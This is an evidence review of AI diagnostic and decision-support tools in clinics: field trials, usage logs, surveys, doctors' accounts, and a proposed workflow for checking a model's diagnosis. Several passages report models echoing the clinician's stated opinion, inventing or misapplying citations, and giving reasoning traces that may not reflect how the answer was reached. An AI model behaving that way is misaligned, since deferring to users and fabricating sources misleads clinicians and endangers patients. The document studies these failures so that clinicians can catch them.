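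Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. About 98% of the patients in each group had no treatment failure, so AI Consult had little room to reduce failures. If the tool prevents a treatment error in 72 of every 1,000 visits, as the 2025 study implies, and one in twenty of those errors would have led to a failure within two weeks, it would prevent about four failures per 1,000 patients. That is close to the trial's estimate, but too few for the trial to confirm. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

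Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of some good decisions. Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she saw after the trial had ended. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was raised, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect and started medication. If she had sent the boy home and his cold had cleared up, the visit might well have counted as a success under the trial's definition.

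The story shows how the tool can help, but not how often it does. Fever itself raises a baby's heart rate, so many such alerts will lead to a normal examination, and nobody has reported how many did. Njeri says she would have missed the murmur without the alert, but she cannot know that.

Better ratings may also overstate the change in care. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so the panel was partly grading text that GPT-4o had written. The trial found little difference in the specific decisions it measured. Officers in the two groups were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, to prescribe malaria drugs inappropriately and to start treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

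Patients' reports are also biased. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of people whom a clinician had given inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may be satisfied because they got an antibiotic they did not need.

The comparison group may also have benefited from AI. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some officers in that group had probably used AI Consult before. Any habits they kept from using it would make the groups more alike.

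### The thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had given a red alert. For each one, the physicians judged the advice, recorded whether the officer had followed it, and decided whether her response was clinically justified.

| Judgement | Result | Number of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| | Neutral | 40 |
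| | Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Officer's response | Followed fully | 195 |
| | Followed partly | 573 |
| | Not followed | 232 |
| Was the response justified? | Yes | 284 |
| | No | 716 |

Bad advice could explain at most 82 of the 716 unjustified responses, because only 82 alerts were neutral or unsafe. At least 634 were responses to advice that the panel considered safe. Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the 716. The most common error was probably a form of under-reliance, in which officers acted on only part of a sound warning.

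The panel may have judged some officers too harshly because it relied on the written record. In the survey for the 2025 study, one clinician complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything and could not keep medicine down. Others may have had good reasons they never wrote down.

Even a 4.2% error rate per alert produces many errors across a clinic network. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If 35% of those visits produced one red alert each, with the same error rate, the tool would give unsafe or inappropriate advice nearly 6,000 times a year, and officers would have to recognise it.

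The review also covers only problems that AI Consult flagged, so it cannot show how many it missed. The 2025 study gives some idea. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis, 35.3% of those that ended with yellow and 20.5% of those that ended with green. Echoing could be part of the reason some visits with errors ended with green, because GPT-4o is given the officer's diagnosis before it comments on it.

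An audit of records from 2024, when clinicians still had to ask for advice, is less reassuring. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Of these harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first notes was fully removed by the final notes. Penda's own review of 100 cases from the same version of the system had found no unsafe advice, although a 7.8% rate would predict about eight cases. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

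### Reviewers who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers who see only the notes give a model too much credit. The study took place in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma. For each of 660 visits, a health worker saw the patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the patient. Later, the physician rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

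The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback, and said that it improved care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans. Given the statistical uncertainty, an improvement of more than about 4 points is unlikely.

Academic physicians also reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients. The team chose these patients because the treating physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large change in harm between the two versions, so errors were more common in this group than usual.

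| Same 59 patients | Academic reviewers, from notes | Physicians who saw the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63.4% | 93.2% |
| Change after AI feedback | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Original plans risking long-term harm | 20.1% | 47.1% |
| Change after AI feedback | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

Both changes were significant when judged by the academic reviewers, but neither was when judged by the treating physicians. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics expected more benefit from the extra treatment that the model recommended. The academics had more training and may have judged the future risks better, or the physicians may have learned from the patients that the treatment was unlikely to work. The model's apparent value depended on who judged it and what they knew, which is a reason for caution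 about the error reductions at Penda.

The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that human review did not filter out the less helpful advice. The conditions were unusual because the health workers did not treat anyone based on their plans and would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician.

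### A model that interviews patients

AI Consult and the Nigerian system read what a clinician has written, while Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) collects the history itself. Brodeur, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. At Beth Israel Deaconess, 100 adults had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician.

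Physicians supervised AMIE's conversations with patients. According to thenote.app's *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, they never had to stop one for safety, AMIE's suggestions matched the final diagnosis in most cases, and patients trusted AI more afterwards. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%. Clinicians received summaries of the conversations before the visit, so some of the agreement may reflect AMIE's influence on their diagnoses. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients received better care. Google Research presents it as a first step beyond synthetic scenarios.

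Agweyu and colleagues cite two more randomised trials from 2026, both of chatbots. Tao and colleagues tested one that helps move patients from primary care to a specialist, and Li and colleagues tested a primary care chatbot they had designed with community members.

### Clinics compared with written cases

Models' results are less impressive in these clinics than on written cases, partly because the models have less information. AI Consult receives only what the officer has typed. In three of the 12 patient safety reports from the 2025 study, the tool could not have helped because the clinician had not recorded the necessary detail or the patient had left early. Even when Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

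Clinic patients also differ from those in published case conferences, which mostly cover rare or puzzling diseases. In the Kenyan trial, 60% of patients had a fever or an infection. When serious disease is uncommon, a thorough list of tests mostly produces negative results. In Nigeria, the model's feedback reduced unnecessary malaria tests by 3.8 percentage points, but increased unnecessary tests for urinary infection by 3.7 points and for anaemia by 5.1 points. Health workers did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three with the feedback. Many marking schemes for written cases would not have penalised the extra tests.

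These trials took place in outpatient clinics, so they do not establish what a model could do on a hospital ward. The emergency-department study of o1 used real hospital records, but the treating doctors never saw the model's answers. Deaths and other serious outcomes are more common among inpatients, so a trial there could detect a benefit with fewer patients, but harmful advice would also do more damage.

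The panel considered 918 of the 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 195. Helping officers respond well to sound alerts could therefore achieve more at Penda than improving the alerts, though models newer than GPT-4o may give better advice.

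## Usage records, surveys and doctors' own reports

At Penda, managers decided when AI Consult would comment on a visit and which alerts an officer had to acknowledge. Most doctors who consult a language model instead open an app when they feel unsure, word the question themselves and decide alone what to do with the answer.

The largest record of this informal use comes from OpenEvidence, a free American service that answers clinicians' questions with a language model and links each answer to medical literature. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues published an analysis of its logs in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, they examined 271 million queries that 952,008 clinicians submitted between January 2024 and June 2026. Of these, 556,200 were physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners and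 physician assistants. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, but it did not fund the study. The JAMA Network licenses content to the company, according to Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

### What clinicians ask

Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the period, and the average user's monthly queries rose from 18 to 39.5. By 2026, 90% of each month's users came back the next month. In Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), Jena contrasts this growth with that of electronic health records, which spread slowly until the government regulated them. Still, active physicians averaged 37.1 queries a month, according to Arab 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). That is fewer than two per working day, so most physicians probably ask about only a small share of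 their patients.

The researchers had a language model sort 38.8 million of the queries by purpose and topic. Questions about treatment and management, such as choosing a drug, adjusting its dose or dealing with complications, made up 33.1% of physicians' queries, and questions about diagnosis made up 13.9%. If the sample is representative, about 24 million of the 172.1 million queries from physicians were about diagnosis. That may be an undercount, because a doctor who asks which drugs can lower a patient's sodium may be looking for a diagnosis, even though the question reads like one about medicines.

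Just over half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget incorrectly describes this figure as the share of physicians who say they use the service for that purpose. The study counted queries and did not survey physicians.

Most research on these models has tested diagnosis, which is not what doctors mainly ask about. Jeannot, a Swiss physician, goes a little too far in concluding that the tools' reliability on treatments and doses remains largely unknown, since the trials of management reasoning and the safety audit by Wu and colleagues both tested treatment decisions. But the audit measured dosing errors only coarsely, and a doctor could easily copy a wrong dose into a prescription.

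### Questions outside the doctor's specialty

Physicians often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such queries ranged from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency doctors, and was about 70% for surgeons and 73% for anaesthetists. In these queries, physicians mostly looked for information about diseases and medicines. Within their own specialties, they more often searched for studies and guidelines.

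Doctors are least able to spot errors outside their own field. A rheumatologist who asks an AI for a colchicine dose will probably notice a wrong answer because she has prescribed the drug many times, but a surgeon may have nothing to compare the answer with.

But the percentages do not show how often doctors ask about problems outside their expertise. Emergency doctors treat every kind of illness, and a classifier might well label a question about chest pain as cardiology even though it is routine for them. Similarly, an anaesthetist has to know about a patient's heart disease before an operation. The logs also do not show what the doctor would have done without the service. An imperfect answer may be safer than a surgeon's memory but less safe than a call to a specialist.

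Physicians within ten years of leaving medical school submitted 61.8% of physicians' queries, and residents and fellows submitted 27.2%. Jeannot reports that Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross ask, in an editorial published with the study, whether ready-made summaries reinforce young doctors' learning or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning.

### Popularity and accuracy

The JAMA study did not measure whether OpenEvidence's answers were right or what happened to the patients. OpenEvidence treats its service's popularity as evidence of quality. In a press release, the company (OpenEvidence, 2026) cites the physician study in Wu and colleagues' revised audit, in which one group could use any tool they liked. Physicians in that group used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other external chatbots combined in 19.8%. The company argues that physicians can tell within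 a handful of queries whether an AI tool is good enough, and do not return to one that fails.

Experiments in which the errors were known give that argument little support. The dermatologists who used CORA, for example, often thought its sources supported a wrong answer. Doctors may also return to a service because it is free and fast. In at least 58% of the responses in the audit, the physicians who were free to choose used none of these chatbots.

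Daniel Nadler, the founder of OpenEvidence, answers critics by saying that doctors use and trust the tool. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a newspaper column, objects that this treats use and trust as the same thing, and so takes the tool's spread as proof that it can be trusted. It is also uncertain how many doctors use it. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) notes that the figure of 65% of American doctors comes from the company itself. An outside survey of 1,000 physicians in 2025 by Offcall, a careers service for doctors, found 45%.

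To find out whether the answers are right, someone has to grade them. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a blinded evaluation from 620 queries that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence. Patel and Jena worked on both this study and the one in *JAMA*. Vishwanath and colleagues, who found that general models outperformed OpenEvidence, also used some real queries.

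Grading the answers does not show what the doctors did with them. To find out, researchers would have to match each query to a patient's record, but OpenEvidence tells physicians not to enter anything that identifies a patient. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, now links to the service from its electronic records without giving the company its patients' data. This protects privacy but leaves the company's logs with no record of how a case turned out.

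### What doctors report in surveys

Surveys cover more tools than one company's logs and can include questions about why doctors use them. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* questioned 1,692 American physicians in January and February. The table shows the share of respondents who had brought each use of AI into their practice, based on the 1,342 who answered that question and 1,183 physicians in the 2024 survey.

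| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Summarizing research went from a minor use of AI to the most common one in two years, while assistive diagnosis rose by only five percentage points. The association's summary states that over 80% of respondents use AI professionally, but its chart shows that this figure includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The other 72% had at least one of the listed uses.

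The association's 17% for assistive diagnosis probably misses some diagnostic uses of AI. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed the 70 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated inpatients at a large teaching hospital in Atlanta. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool. Of the 54 who replied in August and September 2025, 36 used AI in clinical work and 31 (57%) used it to generate differential diagnoses. That is more than three times the association's figure. The gap may arise because inpatient doctors see more cases that are hard to diagnose. It may also arise from how doctors describe the same use. A doctor who asks OpenEvidence what could explain a fever might report that to the association as summarising research, and to Bagla and colleagues as generating a differential diagnosis.

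The two groups may also differ in age. Half of the association's respondents had practised for 20 years or more since their training, whereas recent graduates dominate the OpenEvidence logs. In the Atlanta survey, 16 of 20 respondents aged 35 or under used AI, compared with 20 of 34 older ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but a survey this small could easily miss a real one.

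In the association's survey, 76% of physicians said AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, but 88% had some concern about losing skills. The 88% includes physicians who were only mildly concerned, so it does not show how many saw this as a serious threat. Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more worried than those who had practiced longer. Clinicians at that stage are also the heaviest users in the OpenEvidence logs, at 43.4 queries a month compared with 29.9 among those with 20 years or more.

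### Using AI to check one's own judgement

In a Russian survey in November 2026, the polling service Anketolog.ru asked 650 doctors more directly about self-checking, according to the trade site Sostav. Of these doctors, 31% used AI regularly and another 44% used it several times a month. In the previous three months, 63% had used it for a question about diagnosis, treatment or prescribing. Most (66%) said AI helps them check their own judgement, while 21% said they consider the options it suggests when making a decision and only 3% said they give it a key role. After consulting AI, 59% had revised a decision at least once.

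Those revisions could have been improvements or mistakes. The CORA researchers could count each kind because they knew the right answers, but nobody can do that for the Russian doctors. A doctor who revised one decision in three years also counts the same as one who revises a decision every day.

Half of the doctors said roughly every third or fourth answer needed substantial correction. They most often found errors in medical terminology (37%), followed by incomplete or wrong diagnostic suggestions (36%), inaccurate descriptions of images (33%) and outdated recommendations (31%).

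The 25–33% figure covers only the errors that doctors noticed, so it may differ from the AI's actual error rate. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are seriously flawed and a doctor catches 30 of them. She will report that about a third of the answers need correction, and will count the ten flawed answers she missed among the 70 she considers good. Another doctor who receives only 30 flawed answers out of 100 and catches them all will report the same thing. The figure may also include sound answers that a doctor wrongly "corrected".

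The tools also differ. In a separate poll that Sostav mentions, the most popular chatbot among Russian doctors was DeepSeek, a Chinese general-purpose model. Neither the error rate nor the revisions can be generalized to American doctors who use OpenEvidence.

In Atlanta, 26 of the 36 AI users turned to it to confirm a diagnosis they already suspected. If a doctor names her diagnosis in the question, the AI is more likely to repeat it back to her, which makes the check less useful. In the CNN report *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*, Ida Sim, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, says medical chatbots are less prone to sycophancy than ChatGPT, but the report cites no test of this.

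Doctors also have a reason to describe their use of AI as checking. Bagla and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians judged hypothetical colleagues who relied on AI for their main decisions to be less competent than those who did not use it. The difference was smaller, but still present, when the AI use was described as verification. Some of the 66% may therefore rely on AI more than they admit or realize.

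### Doctors' accounts of their own cases

A doctor's own account could describe the patient, the question put to the AI, its answer and the eventual diagnosis, all of which logs and surveys leave out. The accounts that named American doctors gave to reporters in 2026 contain little of this information.

Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, comes closest to describing a check on his own reasoning. In the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, he calls himself an AI sceptic who at first used OpenEvidence to look up facts. He now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner", and says it challenges his assumptions and makes him consider why he might be wrong. He does not mention changing a diagnosis as a result, or finding out whether such a change was right.

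Long trusts the service because it draws on peer-reviewed research. The JAMA editorial warns against relying on this alone, because the model may misinterpret a study it cites or cite one that does not apply to the patient.

Nicholas Gavin, an emergency doctor at Mount Sinai, describes a night shift in 2025 when a patient arrived with a puzzling set of symptoms. Within seconds, two medical students and a resident were consulting OpenEvidence. Gavin tells the story to show how widespread the app had become, and the article does not report what the app suggested or what the diagnosis was. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, is similarly brief about his own use of OpenEvidence in an interview with WYSU (2026): "I use it all the time. We all do."

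Carolyn Kaufman, a resident at Stanford, gives the least favorable account. She told CNN that chatbots produce the most accurate list of possible diagnoses when she includes every laboratory result and imaging finding. But when she asks other doctors for a second opinion, they "almost never agree" with the chatbot's answer. This suggests that the chatbot often misleads, but doesn't prove it. Kaufman may ask colleagues mainly about answers that already look doubtful, which they would disagree with more often than typical ones. Her colleagues could also be wrong. She does not name the chatbot or describe a case in which the true diagnosis later became known.

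Her habit of asking a colleague is at least a check that does not depend on the model. An anonymous general practitioner quoted by Sermo, an online network for doctors, verifies an OpenEvidence answer only "if I am suspicious". That saves time, but it misses wrong answers that look sound, as many did to the graders of the blood cancer cases.

The most complete account is still the one from Vyonne Njeri, the Kenyan clinical officer, about the baby with a heart murmur. It is a success story, and doctors are likely to tell those more often than failures. A doctor who follows a model's wrong output may never find out, because the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere. If she does find out, she has professional and legal reasons to keep quiet.

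Selective reporting can greatly distort what the public hears. Suppose that doctors change 100 decisions after consulting a model, 50 for the better and 50 for the worse, and that they recount half of the successes and a tenth of the failures. The public would hear 25 good stories and five bad ones, so 83% of the stories would be favourable even though the model had worsened as many decisions as it had improved. If 80 of the changes had been for the better, 95% of the stories would be favourable. Someone who heard only the stories would find it hard to tell these two models apart.

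## How a clinician can check an AI diagnosis

Doctors often don't find out whether a model's advice was right, so they need to check it before acting on it. Barone and colleagues propose a checking workflow for surgeons, but stress that nobody has validated it. The ten steps below are also a proposal. Experiments support some of them, and the others are based only on judgement.

| Step | Error it should catch | Support |
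|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down a differential before asking | The model's answer replaces the doctor's own opinion | Weak and mixed |
| 2. Give the model the findings without that opinion | Echoing | Strong, from experiments |
| 3. Compare its facts with the chart and the patient | Invented, ignored or misread findings | Good evidence of the error, little on the check |
| 4. Look for what is missing | Omitted diagnoses, risks and tests | Good evidence of the error, little on the check |
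| 5. Ask what would count against the leading diagnosis, and look for it | Premature closure | Weak, from exam questions |
| 6. Open the cited source | False or irrelevant citations | Small studies of the error |
| 7. Redo the probability | Wrong starting point or calculation | Sound mathematics, untested as a check |
| 8. Choose the test that best separates the remaining candidates | Tests that cannot change the decision | Judgement, guided by Bayes's theorem |
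| 9. Settle disagreement with new evidence or a colleague | Giving in to the model, or ignoring it | Indirect |
| 10. Record what was relied on | Errors that nobody can trace later | Judgement alone |

### A suspected pulmonary embolism

The following case, including the model's answer and all the probabilities, is invented to show how the steps work. A 58-year-old woman has had two days of breathlessness and a sharp pain when she breathes in. Her doctor considers a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the arteries of the lung. A blood test for fragments of clot is negative. The doctor pastes the patient's record into a model. The record includes a letter about a knee replacement three weeks earlier, and recent surgery makes clots more likely.

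The model overlooks the letter, and its answer states that she has had no recent surgery. It puts the pre-test probability of embolism at 15% and applies a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for the negative test, which gives a post-test probability of about 2%. It concludes that she has probably strained a muscle and can go home without a scan. The answer is well organised and the arithmetic is correct.

### Before the model answers

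Before consulting the model, the doctor writes down the diagnoses she is considering, in this case embolism, a chest infection and a strained muscle. She can then compare the model's answer with an opinion it has not influenced. Trials have found no advantage in answering first, and Barone and colleagues warn that recording an initial judgement can reinforce anchoring. The step is still worth keeping, mainly because it takes seconds.

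She then gives the model the findings but not her opinion, because a model given a doctor's view tends to repeat it. Choosing a more accurate model may not solve this. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) cites research on medical models that read images, in which errors from deferring to the user were only weakly related to a model's size or diagnostic accuracy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a study in which larger models deferred less, although reasoning models sometimes produced arguments for the user's false belief.

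A doctor can also give the model an opinion without noticing, for example by asking "Could this be muscular?" or by including a colleague's note that ends with an assessment. Leaving out findings that don't fit her theory also steers the model, so she should include the whole history and the relevant negative findings. It is probably best to enter everything together. In one case in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), a model committed to an answer by the second turn when laboratory results came early, but waited and answered correctly when they came later.

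### Comparing the answer with the patient

Next, the doctor checks the facts in the answer against the chart and, where the chart may be out of date, asks the patient. In the embolism case, this step finds the error, because the surgical letter contradicts the AI's statement that the patient had no recent surgery. She needs to check only the facts that support the conclusion, which in this case are the risk factors for clotting, the vital signs and the test result.

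Models often misread or ignore important clues. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* classified 928 wrong answers from seven models about patients with digestive symptoms. Missing knowledge explained none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and only 4.2% of GPT-4o's. Claude mostly misread important clues (54.7%) or ignored them (39.1%), and GPT-4o mostly ignored them (72.9%). Those models date from 2024, but *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* also lists missed clues and neglected negative findings among recurring errors.

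A doctor in the trial by Everett and colleagues caught an error this way. The model had described a patient with a recorded temperature of only 99.6°F (37.6°C) as having a fever, and it corrected the error when the doctor pointed it out. One example does not show how often doctors who check will notice such errors.

If the model had not mentioned surgery, its answer would have contained no false statement to catch. The doctor therefore also looks for what is missing, starting with the cannot-miss diagnoses. For this patient, they include an embolism, a heart attack, a collapsed lung and a tear in the aorta. For each one, she asks whether anything about the patient justifies setting it aside. She then does the same for the main risk factors for clots, such as surgery, cancer, immobility and previous clots. Both lists should come from her own knowledge or a reference work, because a list from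 the same model may have the same gap. Omissions account for most of the severe errors in the safety audit by Wu and colleagues, but the audit did not test whether doctors who look for omissions find them.

To guard against premature closure, the doctor asks what evidence would count against the leading diagnosis and then looks for it. A low oxygen level or a swollen calf would count against a strained muscle, and she can check for both in a minute or two.

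Questioning a diagnosis without looking for evidence may achieve very little. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer a set of medical exam questions eight times each. It gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers. The researchers then retrieved documents that might support other answers and added them to the prompt with neutral wording. The model abandoned 12.0% of its wrong answers and 3.6% of its right ones.

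These figures imply that about a third of the changed answers had originally been wrong, compared with 13% of all the unanimous answers. Among the unchanged answers, 12% were wrong. A doctor who adds contrary evidence should therefore treat a changed answer as a warning but take little reassurance from an unchanged one. The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it offers only weak support for using this check with patients.

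### Checking the source and the probability

Suppose the model claims that a negative blood test rules out an embolism, and cites a guideline. When the doctor opens the guideline, she finds that the rule applies only to patients who were unlikely to have an embolism before the test. The citation is real, but the rule does not cover a patient who has just had a knee replacement.

Studies have found that AI tools sometimes cite papers that do not exist, or real papers that do not support the claim. In *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, a test of writing about eye disease, every tool except OpenEvidence produced many fictitious or incomplete citations. In *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations*, 23 of the 25 citations that Gemini gave in answers about knee injuries supported the claim. One did not, and in the other case Gemini presented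 the researchers' hypothesis as a fact. These samples are small, and the error rate depends on the tool.

A model can misapply a relevant source. Barone and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model received the guideline on preventive antibiotics for surgery, yet its advice still carried a clinically significant prescribing risk in 2 of 20 scenarios. The CORA study showed that a general impression that a source supports a claim is not enough. The doctor therefore needs to find the passage that supports the claim and check that it fits her patient.

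Next, the doctor recalculates the probability from her own starting estimate, which is 40% in this example. She could get this estimate from a clinical risk score that counts recent surgery.

| | Without the surgery | With the surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test probability | 15% | 40% |
| Pre-test odds | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Odds after multiplying by 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.067 |
| Post-test probability | about 2% | about 6% |

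Among 1,000 patients like her, about 62 would have an embolism despite the negative test, not 17. If missing an embolism does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, the threshold for scanning is again 1 in 21, or about 5%. A clinician who relied on the model's figure would therefore send her home, even though the corrected figure is high enough to justify a scan.

The doctor only has to judge whether her patient's pre-test probability is above about one in three, so the 40% estimate does not have to be exact. With a likelihood ratio of 0.1, any pre-test probability above that level gives a post-test probability above the 5% threshold.

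The doctor should check the inputs before the arithmetic. Repeating the model's multiplication would not have found the mistake, because 15% and a ratio of 0.1 do give about 2%. Calculation errors outside medicine often have a similar cause. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, about a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors came from a wrong method, formula or assumption.

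### From the answer to a decision

A useful test gives different results depending on which of the remaining diagnoses is true. Suppose a chest X-ray is normal in 30% of patients with an embolism and 30% of those without one. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the result leaves the probability of an embolism at 6%, though the X-ray might still reveal a chest infection. Now suppose a CT scan of the lung arteries is positive in 90% of patients with an embolism and 5% of those without. If its errors are unrelated to those of the blood test, a positive scan would raise the probability from 6% to about 55%, and a negative one would lower it to 0.7%. The doctor would act differently on these two results, so the CT scan is the better test. Bayes's theorem supports choosing tests this way, but whether doing so improves care when doctors work with a model is a matter of judgement.

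If the doctor and the model still disagree, she should look for new evidence or ask a colleague instead of arguing with the model, which may agree with her only because she objected. In the embolism case, the scan provides the new evidence. Barone and colleagues suggest escalating a disagreement if it remains after checking the sources and could change the choice, dose or timing of treatment.

A colleague can help check the diagnosis because doctors and models tend to make different mistakes. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, the models omitted the correct diagnosis from their lists in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual doctor named it 30–38% of the time. The clinician should describe the patient before mentioning the model's answer, or the colleague may anchor on it.

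Finally, the doctor records what she relied on. Barone and colleagues suggest marking each check as supported, contradicted, unavailable or not applicable. Here she need only note that the model missed the knee replacement, that the revised probability was 6%, and that she ordered a scan. A colleague who later reads the model's advice in the record will know not to trust the 2%.

### Common shortcuts

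Most of these steps take effort, so clinicians may want a model to do the checking. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI* reports that researchers suggest patients ask the model to re-evaluate its reasoning or ask a different model for a second opinion. Doctors can also read the reasoning trace or ask the model how confident it is.

A model's reasoning trace can help a doctor find facts to check, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Its coherence is also a poor sign of accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured how well the reasons behind each unanimous answer supported one another. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the more coherent reasons only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

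Asking a model "Are you sure?" makes little difference to its accuracy. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, Siam, Varela and colleagues (2025) asked four models this after each of 376 exam questions. The models changed 4–8% of their answers, but the net effect ranged from two fewer correct answers (a loss of 0.53 percentage points) to one more (a gain of 0.27).

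A more detailed request for self-review did not reliably help either. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) told GPT-4o to critically review its own reasoning and revise any errors, up to ten times. Its accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% on one set of questions, but fell from 91.4% to 90.6% on another and from 70.8% to 69.0% on a third. On each set, it left more than 85% of its first answers unrevised. Newer models may review themselves better, but a model that missed a surgical letter the first time may well miss it again on review.

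Stated confidence is somewhat more informative in the best models. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate their certainty on 2,000 exam questions. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 and 13 for GPT-4o. It also varied by subject, from 4 points for skin disease to 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

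A model's average confidence can closely match its accuracy without helping a clinician identify wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence would match perfectly, but its confidence would be the same for every patient. A similar problem appeared in a masked version of a breast-cancer tissue test in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*. The models reported an average confidence of 67.6 out of 100, were right about half the time, and were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

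A second model is a useful check only if it makes different errors from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined models' answers to general-knowledge questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies made them.

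*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found stronger overlap in models' errors. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Medical evidence is mixed on whether different AI models make the same mistakes. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 misdiagnosed 16 cases, and Gemini Pro 3 made the same mistake in 12 of them. But *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 tended to fail on different types of question. That pattern is uncertain because Gemini made only nine errors on the 233 questions and Claude only eight.

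The value of agreement between two models depends largely on how many errors they share. Suppose each model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one case, and the answers they agree on will be wrong about 1% of the time. If the second model repeats three-quarters of the first model's errors, as in the study of mouth diseases, the answers they agree on will be wrong about 8% of the time, which is hardly better than using one model alone. But when the models disagree, the first will be wrong about half the time, so disagreement is a strong reason to look again.

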